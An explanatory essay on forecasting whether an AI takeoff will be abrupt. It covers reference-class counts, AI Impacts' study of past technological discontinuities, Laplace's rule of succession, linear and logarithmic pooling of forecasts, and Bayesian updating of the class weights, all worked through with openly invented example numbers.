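The arithmetic from here on uses an example with invented rules and counts. Suppose the technology class includes every technology that a tenth of the world's workers came to rely on and whose performance was recorded for thirty years beforehand, and that eighteen technologies qualify. The evolution class includes every lineage known to have reached human-level general intelligence, so it has one member. The forecaster defines "abrupt" using Christiano's test, with the number of years left open. A case is abrupt if its measure doubles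 within some period and had never before completed a doubling in a period four times as long. Suppose one of the eighteen technologies was abrupt, and the forecaster judges the evolutionary transition abrupt too.

AI Impacts applied this open-ended test to the whole history of world output in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It found only two apparent abrupt cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably also passed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though records for that period are sparse. The written definition also settled a case that someone judging by eye could have decided either way. AI Impacts did not count the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, even though output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that, because a slightly earlier stretch of 1,200 years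 did contain a doubling.

A definition of abrupt progress also has to deal with things that start from nothing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number of these scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. If such steps counted, every invention would be abrupt, so AI Impacts treats them separately. The doubling test excludes them anyway, because doubling zero gives zero.

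### AI Impacts' count of past jumps

AI Impacts also tried to estimate how often technologies jump, as a baseline for AI. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for steep graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they selected cases without a formal procedure and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

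They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend. Robustness matters because almost any new point will miss a line drawn through a few scattered ones.

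AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas and gives these totals:

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

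Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Chess program ratings never jumped even ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Some results depend heavily on the curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the steeper, hyperbolic curve that fitted warship sizes better.

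The 32% in the bottom row can't be used directly as a base rate for takeoff, because some of the trends run for thousands of years and a longer record has more chances to contain a jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% over a decade, but such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The takeoff question is whether AI will cross a particular stretch of ability abruptly, so 14% is perhaps the closest match. A forecaster should choose which measure to use before seeing the numbers, because 1% and 32% would lead to very different forecasts.

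The researchers' method of choosing cases inflates all these figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. If people suggest 30 of those 50 and only 64 of the other 950, then 32% of the suggested trends contain a jump, although the true rate is 5%. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound on the rate in similar trends. The researchers also examined some trends over only part of their history and could have missed jumps, which would lower the figures, but by less.

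Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, still came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), she explains that she had thought there were few good examples because they were hard to find, but her team then found many jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same search as an outside view and concludes that large jumps in highly optimized domains are rare. This is compatible with Grace's conclusion, since jumps can be more common than she expected and still be rare.

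Good data allow a stricter membership rule. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. They considered a capability only if its product category had at least 1,000 records, at least 320 of those records gave a value for it, and the value had changed by a factor of about 1.4. After reviewing what the attributes meant, they kept 204 capabilities. They counted an advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% from one observation to the next. Among 29 hand-picked capabilities that they studied more closely, 77.8% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year.

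Measured this way, technological progress looks jumpy almost everywhere, but a 26% gain is much smaller than a century of progress at once. M'Hamdi and Jeong also report that 79.3% of the gain over three-year windows came in the first year. They only used windows that began with an advance, which made a high share likely. Even their membership rule depends slightly on outcomes, since it drops capabilities that hardly changed. The rule's advantage is that others can see this and test a different threshold.

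### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to turn a count into a probability is to use the share of abrupt cases, but the evolution class's single case would then make an abrupt takeoff certain. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids the problem:

probability = (abrupt cases + 1) / (cases + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the extra terms as two virtual cases, one of each outcome, which the forecaster adds to the real ones. The rule also follows if every case in the class has the same unknown chance *p* of being abrupt, independently of the others, and the forecaster considers all values of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing any cases. After *k* abrupt cases out of *n*, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, and the average of *p*, weighted by plausibility,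 is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

In the running example, the two probabilities to combine are 0.10 (2/20), from one abrupt case in 18 technologies, and 0.67 (2/3), from one abrupt case in one evolutionary transition.

The estimates rest on very different amounts of evidence. With no cases, the rule gives 0.50. Each estimate is a weighted average of that 0.50 and the observed share, with a weight of 2/(*n* + 2) on the 0.50. This weight is one-tenth for the technology class and two-thirds for the evolution class, where the single observed transition only moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67. The evolution estimate therefore mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

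Changing that assumption can change the probability substantially. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a different starting distribution, equivalent to adding half a virtual case of each kind, which gives 0.75 for evolution and 0.08 for technology. A forecaster who thinks abrupt changes are unusual could instead add one virtual abrupt case and nine virtual gradual ones. This gives 2/11, or 0.18, for the same evolutionary transition and 2/28, or 0.07, for the technologies. The technology figure stays between 0.07 and 0.10 under all three starting points, but the evolution figure ranges from 0.18 to 0.75.

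The starting point of 50% is the rule's best-known weakness in AI forecasting. Epoch AI points out that someone who applied the rule at the field's founding conference in 1956, counting each year of research as one trial, would have predicted a 50% chance of general AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson's report on AI timelines, which the Epoch AI page explains, replaces the 50% with a much lower figure based on several reference classes. It also lets the forecaster choose how firmly to hold that estimate by setting a number of "virtual successes". If the starting estimate is 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

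A single probability also doesn't show how little the forecaster knows. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) criticizes both Laplace's and Jeffreys's estimates for this. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the underlying rate lies between about 0.02 and 0.23 for the technology class, and between about 0.22 and 0.97 for the evolution class. The average is enough to give the probability for the next case, but the forecaster should report the range too, because a few more evolutionary cases could change the estimate a lot.

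The rule also fails when the cases are not independent draws with the same chance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which each year of life counts as a successful trial, so a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old has an 81/82 chance. Anyone who knows about ageing would give the ten-year-old the better chance. The rule uses only the count, so anything else a forecaster knows about the cases has to enter through the membership rule or a later adjustment.

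### Merging the classes

Putting all nineteen cases in one class would be simpler. Two of them were abrupt, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/21, or 0.14. Keeping the classes separate gives 0.10 and 0.67, and the forecaster then decides how much weight to give each.

Merging also settles that decision, but by class size. The merged figure of 0.14 is the same as a weighted average of 0.10 and 0.67 in which evolution has a weight of about 8%. If the forecaster finds eighteen more technologies, again with one abrupt case among them, the merged count becomes 3 in 37, which gives 0.10. Evolution's implied weight then falls to about 4%, although nobody has learned anything about whether AI resembles it. There are many more recorded technologies than known origins of general intelligence, so merging will almost always favour the technology class.

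Merging is right when the forecaster has no reason to think that AI resembles some of the cases more than others. AI Impacts' results show why treating the cases as equally similar to AI is often a poor assumption, even among technologies. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a large jump. None of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had one. Laplace's rule gives 12/18, or 0.67, for the product features and 1/8, or 0.13, for the main-job measures. The average over all 38 trends describes neither group. But a forecaster who decides which group AI belongs to after seeing these numbers has chosen cases by their outcomes.

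### Errors in the counts

Choosing cases by outcome affects the evolution class even more than the technology class, because each case changes the probability more. Adding Ngo's two candidates, the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, would make the count 3 out of 3 and raise the probability from 0.67 to 0.80. But a search for jumps can only add abrupt cases. It would be fairer to take a list of major evolutionary changes that somebody else made for another purpose and judge every item on it, including the slow ones.

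Gaps in the data also tend to push estimates up, because steady progress looks like a leap if nobody recorded the intermediate steps. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) raises this objection to many supposed technological breakthroughs, and claims that no known result had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. AI Impacts had the same problem with two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788. Each appeared to be more than a thousand years ahead of its trend, but the researchers thought their ignorance of such early machines could easily explain this.

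Counting related technologies as independent can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the eighteen technologies are only nine separate developments, because the forecaster listed several smooth ones twice. One abrupt case in nine gives 2/11, or 0.18, so the original 0.10 was too low. If the forecaster instead counts the one abrupt development three times under different names, 3 in 20 gives 4/22, also 0.18, which is too high. Either way, the estimate looks better supported than it is. In AI Impacts' data, four of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps come from three related trends in how fast things could cross the Atlantic. Grace reports the number of events as well as the number of trends because a researcher can define as many similar trends as they like.

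A change of measure between classes is harder to notice. AI Impacts describes the step from apes to humans as a jump "in returns, if not in intelligence itself", meaning that what our ancestors could achieve may have jumped even if their intelligence did not. If the forecaster measured brain size instead and judged the transition gradual, the count would be 0 in 1 and the probability would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. The choice of measure can also change how a technology is classified. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. If the one abrupt technology in the running example turned out to be gradual on a measure of cost, the technology class would give 1/20, or 0.05.

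Measuring ability in the evolution class and economic output in the technology class makes the two look further apart than they are. Output adds up many activities, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that when contributions can substitute for one another, a jump in one often causes no jump in the total. People had brains like ours for well over 100,000 years before farming began, yet AI Impacts estimates that at the growth rate at the end of that period, world output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. Whatever leap in ability separated humans from apes had not yet produced fast economic growth. A forecaster who wants a probability for the takeoff test should therefore either measure output in both classes, or measure ability in both and estimate separately how quickly ability turns into output.

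The evolution class also has an observer selection effect, because anyone who studies the origin of intelligence belongs to a lineage in which it arose. This biases the estimated rate of abrupt rises in intelligence only if abrupt and slow rises differ in how likely they are to reach human level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all rises on all planets are abrupt, and that these are twice as likely to reach human level before some catastrophe ends them. Two-thirds of the planets with observers would then have an abrupt history, and observers who assumed that their own planet was typical would overestimate the rate. Nobody knows whether the likelihoods differ, but it is easier to think of reasons for an upward bias, since a slow rise leaves more time for something to go wrong.

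Philosophers have mostly discussed this effect as a problem for estimating how hard intelligence is to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined several ways of correcting for it, which give different answers. Animals that developed complex learning and memory independently of our ancestors are one useful source of evidence, because humans would exist whether or not those animals had done so. They could also be evidence about speed. If the abilities of crows or octopuses rose suddenly too, those cases would be free of this bias and would give the evolution class more than one member.

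The species between apes and humans are extinct, so comparing living animals shows a gap where there was once a series. This makes the transition seem more abrupt than it was.

### The catch-all

Even careful counts help only if AI resembles the cases in at least one class. The catch-all is the weight a forecaster reserves for the possibility that none of the listed classes fits. Features of AI that no member of either class shares, such as the ability to help design its own successor, can justify some weight here. Davidson's model of AI timelines includes a similar term, the probability that general AI is impossible. This term has to be separate because a smooth starting distribution over the chance of success puts no weight on a chance of exactly zero. According to Epoch AI, this and his other extensions mostly had little effect on his results.

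The catch-all has no members to count, so the running example uses 0.50, which is what Laplace's rule gives for zero cases. This figure represents ignorance, and a forecaster who thinks abrupt changes are unusual in general could reasonably use 0.10 instead. With an illustrative weight of 10% on the catch-all, switching from 0.50 to 0.10 lowers the combined forecast by four percentage points, which is tolerable. With a weight of 50%, it would lower the forecast by 20 points, and only half the weight would be left for the reference classes.

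The catch-all's probability of 0.50 lies between the two classes' 0.10 and 0.67, so adding it cannot move the forecast outside that range. It becomes more useful when evidence arrives that was unlikely under both classes. A forecaster who had divided all the weight between evolution and technology would then have to shift weight toward whichever class fit the evidence less badly, and could not conclude that both were poor guides.

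## Averaging the forecasts with fixed weights

In the running example, with its invented counts, the technology class gives an abrupt takeoff a probability of 0.10 and the evolution class gives it 0.67. A forecaster who wants a single number has to choose weights and average the two. A weight of 0.7 on technology can mean at least three different things, and which kind of average makes sense depends on the meaning.

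### What a weight can mean

A weight can be the probability that a class is the right one. This assumes that one class is a reliable guide to AI, but the forecaster doesn't know which. A weight of 0.7 on technology then means a 70% chance that technology is the right class. The forecaster multiplies each class's forecast probability by its weight and adds the results. This is a linear pool, and it follows from the rules of probability. If the forecaster revises the weights as evidence arrives, the method becomes Bayesian model averaging.

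This meaning has two versions, and *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review, mentions a debate about them from the early 1980s. In one version, the weight is the probability that a model represents the true process. In the other, it is the probability that the model will forecast better than its rivals. A forecaster can use the second version without believing that any model is true, but it is circular for a single yes-or-no event. If takeoff is abrupt, the evolution class will have forecast better, and if takeoff is gradual, the technology class will have. The probability that evolution does better is therefore the probability of an abrupt takeoff, which is what the forecaster was trying to find. The first version avoids this circularity, but its probabilities have to cover every possibility, so it needs a catch-all.

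The forecaster can also base the weights on past accuracy, comparing each source's past forecasts with what happened and giving more weight to sources with smaller errors. One common rule makes each weight inversely proportional to the source's past average squared error, so sources with average squared errors of 4 and 12 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights can be used in either type of pool, and the past forecasts also show which pool would have done better. For takeoff, however, there are no past forecasts to compare with outcomes.

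Finally, a weight can be a degree of similarity. AI may resemble technologies in most respects and evolution in a few, in which case both classes are partly informative. The 0.7 then measures similarity rather than probability, so a forecaster could be certain that neither class is the right one and still give technologies more weight. The natural method is to let each class move the forecast away from a common starting point in proportion to how closely it resembles AI, as a logarithmic pool does. A forecaster can get the similarity scores by comparing features one at a time.

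People easily confuse different meanings of a weight. Someone might judge AI to be 70% similar to past technologies and then use 0.7 in a linear pool as if it were a probability. The similarity and the probability could differ a lot, because AI could share many features with past technologies but differ in the one feature that makes progress abrupt.

### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives

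0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.38.

The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and 0.67 to odds of 2 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are −2.20 and 0.69, and their average is −0.75. Raising *e* to the power −0.75 gives odds of 0.47, and dividing 0.47 by 1.47 gives a probability of 0.32.

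Suppose the forecaster thinks technology is the better guide and gives it a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for evolution. The linear pool is then 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27. The weighted average of the log odds is −1.33, so the logarithmic pool is 0.21.

Suppose the forecaster also gives the catch-all, with its probability of 0.50, a weight of 0.2. The other two classes then share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before, so technology gets 0.56 and evolution 0.24. The linear pool is 0.056 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.32. In the logarithmic pool, a probability of 0.50 has log odds of zero, so adding the catch-all only shrinks the earlier −1.33 by a fifth, to −1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.26.

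| Technology | Evolution | Catch-all | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | none | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The logarithmic pool is lower in every row because log odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so the technology class's 0.10 pulls the forecast more than the evolution class's 0.67 does. In this example, moving from equal weights to 0.7 and 0.3 changes the forecast by 11 points, while switching the type of pool changes it by about six. The weights deserve more of the forecaster's attention, but the choice of pool also matters.

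### When each pool is defensible

The doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the logarithmic pool in terms of evidence. Suppose several experts start from the same probability and each then sees some evidence. In log odds, each expert's final forecast is the starting forecast plus the strength of their evidence. Averaging these log odds therefore gives the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength.

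Whether to average evidence or add it up depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. The thesis illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with all values equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and both raise their probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined probability is 2/3, and both pools give it. If they saw different flips, there are two heads to learn from and the right probability is 3/4, but both pools still give 2/3, which is too close to the starting point.

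Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from the starting point. According to the thesis, one study of real forecasts got good results by making the weights in a logarithmic pool add up to two instead of one. Two equally weighted forecasts then each get a weight of one, so the forecaster adds the evidence from both. In the running example, Laplace's rule starts both classes at 0.50, which is zero in log odds. Adding −2.20 and 0.69 gives −1.50, or a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.32 for the equally weighted average.

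The coin example also helps to choose between the pools for takeoff. If AI, the eighteen technologies and the evolutionary transition all had the same chance of being abrupt, they would be like flips of one coin, and the forecaster should merge the counts, which gives 0.14. A forecaster who keeps the classes separate thinks they may be different coins and doesn't know which one AI is. If the forecaster weights each class by the probability that AI has the same chance of being abrupt as that class, the resulting mixture is a linear pool, so the linear pool is better justified for weights of this kind.

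The logarithmic pool is more suitable when the forecasts come from people who have each weighed everything they know. If two colleagues had both considered evolution and technology and arrived at 0.10 and 0.67, their forecasts would not depend on mutually exclusive assumptions. Each would summarize partly different evidence about the same event. According to the thesis, logarithmic pools typically do better than linear ones on real forecasts of this kind.

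*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the linear pool has coherent marginalization and the logarithmic pool does not, so the logarithmic answer can depend on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster splits abrupt takeoffs into those where output doubles within a month and those where it takes longer, and that the evolution class's 0.67 becomes 0.60 and 0.07, while the technology class's 0.10 becomes 0.01 and 0.09. An equally weighted logarithmic pool over the three outcomes gives the two abrupt ones a total of 0.22. The same pool over two outcomes gave 0.32, although neither class's total probability of an abrupt takeoff has changed. The linear pool gives 0.38 both ways.

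With a linear pool, the forecast depends on whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging. If an observation is three times as probable when takeoff will be abrupt, updating each class and then averaging with equal weights gives 0.55, while averaging first and then updating gives 0.65. The logarithmic pool gives 0.59 either way, because it has a property called external Bayesianity, which means the order doesn't affect the result. For takeoff, the linear pool's fault is less serious, because it disappears if the forecaster also lets the evidence change the weights.

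### Forecasts close to zero or one

The pools differ most when one forecast is nearly certain. The thesis illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and each of the others 49.98%. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Anyone who trusts both experts should be nearly sure that the monster is under the third bed. The linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98%, but the logarithmic pool raises it to about 95%.

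A logarithmic pool is clearly better in that example, but it can go badly wrong for takeoff. Suppose the technology class had 998 members and none of them were abrupt. Laplace's rule would then give 0.001 instead of 0.10. With equal weights, the linear pool would fall only from 0.38 to 0.33, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.32 to 0.04. The experts looking for the monster had each ruled out a bed by checking it, but that many smooth technologies would be good evidence only that technologies improve smoothly, not that AI will behave like one. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that evolution is the right guide, the probability of an abrupt takeoff must be at least half of 0.67, however many smooth technologies there are.

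A probability of exactly 0 or 1 causes an even bigger problem. The evolution class has only one case, and it was abrupt, so the raw share of abrupt cases would have given a probability of 1. A logarithmic pool would then give 1 for any positive weight on evolution, even 1%. With the same 1% weight and the technology class at 0.10, a linear pool would give 0.11.

The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools depends partly on which errors the forecaster most wants to avoid. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect each pool to a scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasts according to what happened. The linear pool corresponds to the quadratic score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 score nearly the same. The logarithmic pool corresponds to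 the logarithmic score, under which those two forecasts score very differently if the event happens. Someone who would act differently at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. This doesn't remove the objection that a near-zero probability from one class depends on that class being the right one.

### Averaging durations

When the question is how long takeoff will last, each class gives a number of years. Suppose the evolution class points to half a year and the technology class to ten years. With equal weights the average is 5.25 years, which neither class supports. Planning for that average would be a mistake, because a safety programme that needed five years would be far too slow if takeoff lasted half a year and would have five years to spare if it lasted ten.

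The forecaster should instead combine the whole distributions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one class gives a bell curve centred on half a year with a standard deviation of 0.2 years, and the other gives one centred on ten years with a standard deviation of two years. The linear pool of these curves has two peaks, at about half a year and ten years, and gives only about a 5% chance that takeoff will last between 3.1 and 7.4 years.

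*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, gives the variance of such a mixture as the average variance of the parts plus the weighted average of the squared distances between their means and the combined mean. In this example, the first term is about 2 and the second about 22.6, so disagreement between the parts makes up more than 90% of the variance. The standard deviation of the mixture is about five years, but a forecaster who reports "5.25 years, give or take five" hides the gap in the middle of the distribution.

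The review also describes quantile averaging, which matches the two distributions percentile by percentile and averages the durations. It reports two studies that found this preferable overall to a linear pool, one of which attributed this partly to linear pools being generally too spread out. Here quantile averaging would give a single bell curve centred on 5.25 years with a standard deviation of 1.1. It would put 95% of the probability between 3.1 and 7.4 years, where the mixture puts only 5%. A logarithmic pool doesn't help either. It gives a single peak at about 0.6 years because the evolution class's narrow curve outweighs the technology class's wide one, even though that narrowness was an invented assumption.

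Quantile averaging makes sense if several forecasters are estimating the same quantity with some error, since the truth may well lie between their estimates. It makes less sense when the forecasts come from rival accounts of how AI will develop, because the truth is then more likely to be near one of them. The median of a two-peaked mixture is also an unreliable summary. In this example, it jumps from 0.6 to 8.9 years as the weight on technology rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The forecaster should describe each peak separately and give its weight.

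### Evidence that combining forecasts helps

There is a lot of research on combining forecasts, and Clemen calls the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining improves accuracy, for both human judgements and statistical models. In many cases, a simple average gave a large improvement.

Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, collected 30 comparisons in which researchers had made forecasts without knowing the outcomes and had reported how the equally weighted average performed against its components. The average had errors about 12.5% lower than the typical component, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. Nine of the comparisons combined only two forecasts, and their reductions averaged about the same. In one of these, two surveys of companies' investment plans had errors of 4.4% and 4.0% over six years, and averaging their forecasts gave an error of 3.5%.

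Combining forecasts reduces error more when they come from different kinds of methods. In a study of company earnings that Armstrong describes, combining two judgement-based forecasts reduced the error by 0.6%, combining two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and combining a judgement with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%. Gains also tended to grow with the forecasting horizon. The study closest to the subject of takeoff tested seven methods for extrapolating the spread of technologies on 47 data sets. In 77% of the tests, a combined forecast beat the method that had best fitted the past data.

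Arithmetic guarantees part of this success. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's course notes, *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, show that under common scoring rules the average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. In the running example, with equal weights and squared error as the penalty, the two classes' penalties average 0.46 if takeoff is abrupt and 0.23 if it is gradual. The linear pool's penalties are 0.38 and 0.15, which is 0.08 lower in both cases. So it is not surprising that combining beat the typical component in all 30 of Armstrong's comparisons, and the informative result is the size of the gain.

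### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A simple average of forecasts often does as well as, or better than, one that gives more weight to sources with smaller past errors. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, since one would expect the weighting to help. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third among all entries for yearly data in the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 data series.

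The usual explanation is that weights estimated from limited data contain errors of their own. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 12. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which give a combined standard deviation of 7.7. Equal weights give 7.8, so finding the best weights would reduce it by only about 0.1. If a forecaster estimates weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from a short record, the result is 8.4, which is worse than using equal weights. Allowing for correlations between the errors makes the estimates even less stable. Clemen notes that researchers who tested this on real data concluded that forecasters should usually ignore the correlations.

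Recent work mostly supports equal weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), on forecasting stock returns, warns that weights that are best in theory may be estimated imprecisely in small samples. In simulations, *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) found that equal weights did about as well as estimated weights when the series in the data differed modestly from one another, but worse when the differences were very small or very large. *The Simulacrum* (2026) tries to solve the puzzle of why equal weights often beat estimated ones. It trains a neural network on artificial data that mixes two standard forecasting models in known proportions, so that the network can learn to recover the right weights. This is only possible if somebody can write down the processes that generate the data.

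*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are best. One is that all the forecasts are expected to perform equally well, which the paper describes as arguably a plausible default for a forecaster who is unsure whether they will. With two forecasts and a squared penalty, that condition alone is enough. The pool's penalty is lower than the average penalty by the product of the two weights times the squared gap between the forecasts, and that product is largest when both weights are 0.5.

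This argument for equal weights assumes a fixed list of forecasts. It is harder to apply to evolution and technology, because equal weights for takeoff depend on how the forecaster divides up the classes.

### Does the evidence apply to takeoff?

The most important difference between the studies and the takeoff forecast is that the studies measure accuracy over repeated forecasts. The comparisons that Armstrong collected cover between 6 and 6,560 forecasts each, all with known outcomes. Averages do well over many forecasts because different sources are wrong on different occasions. In Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's forecasts from their own students, the class average beat 67.8% of the students on one question and 91.5% over five questions. There will be at most one takeoff, so the average will be tested at most once.

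Repeated forecasting also lets forecasters learn weights. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a forecaster who adjusts the weights after every outcome will, over time, do almost as well as someone who had known the best fixed weights from the start. The total shortfall grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. The limit on the average shortfall per forecast is therefore a tenth as large after 100 outcomes as after one, but the theorem doesn't help forecasters choose weights when there are no outcomes to learn from.

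In Armstrong's simplest illustration, one forecast is 40, another is 60 and the truth is 50, so their average is exactly right. Errors can't cancel this way in forecasts of the probability of a single yes-or-no event. The outcome will be 0 or 1, so 0.10 and 0.67 will be either both too high or both too low. The pool's guaranteed advantage of 0.08 comes only from the squared penalty, which grows disproportionately with the size of the miss. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome, the pool would do exactly as well as a class chosen at random does on average.

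The two classes' errors are probably correlated too. Averaging works best with very different sources, and evolution and technology are less different here than they look, because the same forecaster wrote both membership rules, used the same definition of "abrupt" and applied Laplace's rule to both counts. Both classes also leave out whatever is new about AI. If this makes takeoff more abrupt than anything in either class, both probabilities are too low and averaging can't correct them. One of the studies Armstrong describes found an average correlation of 0.92 between stock analysts' forecasts. When two equally accurate forecasts have errors this closely correlated, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 2%, compared with 29% for independent errors. Nobody can measure the correlation for takeoff, because that would require data from many takeoffs.

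Reference classes also differ in kind from economists' forecasts. An economist's forecast of next year's growth draws on the history of growth, and even a bad one is a forecast of the right quantity. The evolution class is a record of something else, which may or may not be relevant to AI. Averaging a relevant record with an irrelevant one can easily be worse than using the relevant one alone.

So the 12.5% figure isn't a good reason to expect a better takeoff forecast. The mathematical guarantee that does apply is that, under a squared penalty, the linear pool will do better than picking a class by coin toss. That is useful to a forecaster who can't tell which class is better, but the pool won't necessarily beat the better class.

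Some of Armstrong's practical advice also applies to takeoff. He recommends combining forecasts by a written, mechanical rule, and fixing the weights before seeing the forecasts when emotions are involved. In an experiment he cites, people chose weights that did worse than equal ones when they had poor feedback about their sources' accuracy, and better when they had good feedback. Takeoff forecasters have no feedback, which is a reason to distrust finely tuned weights. A forecaster who departs from equal weights, as with 0.56 for technology, 0.24 for evolution and 0.20 for the catch-all, should therefore give a reason for the difference. That reason matters more than the exact weights, since moving 0.04 from evolution to technology changes the linear pool by about two percentage points.

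## Changing the weights as evidence comes in

Fixed weights ignore everything that happens after the forecaster chooses them. In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the probability that a class is the right guide to AI, and it changes as evidence arrives. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) gives the general formula. For reference classes, it amounts to four steps:

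1. Give each class a prior weight.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the class gave to what the forecaster has now observed.
3. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the new weights sum to one.
4. Recalculate the linear pool with the new weights.

In the running example, which uses invented counts, technology has a weight of 0.70 and evolution 0.30, and the linear pool gives an abrupt takeoff a probability of 0.27. Suppose the forecaster observes something that had a 40% chance if evolution is the right guide and a 20% chance if technology is. Multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.12 for evolution and 0.14 for technology, which sum to 0.26. Evolution's new weight is 0.12/0.26, or 0.46, and technology's is 0.54. The pooled probability of an abrupt takeoff rises to 0.46 × 0.67 + 0.54 × 0.10 = 0.36.

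Only the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, matters, so 4% and 2% would have given the same answer. If the ratio is one, the weights don't change, however surprising the observation was. If it is two, the odds on evolution double, here from 3:7 to 6:7. Four independent observations of this strength would raise evolution's weight from 0.30 to 0.87.

The probability that a class assigns to an observation is an average across the versions of that class. Suppose the evolution class implies only that a jump will come in one of the next ten years, each equally likely. If the jump comes in the fourth year, the class gave that year a probability of 10%, and its supporters can't claim to have expected the fourth year all along. A vague class is hard to refute because it spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it also gains little weight when one of them occurs.

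Some observations are also direct evidence about abruptness, so the forecaster has to update each class's forecast as well as the weights. Suppose the classes start with equal weights and an observation is three times as probable if takeoff will be abrupt as if it won't. Technology's forecast rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and evolution's from 0.67 to 0.86. Evolution's weight also rises, from 0.50 to 0.66, because the observation was more probable under its higher forecast of an abrupt takeoff. With both updated, the pooled forecast is 0.65, the same as if the forecaster had pooled first and then updated.

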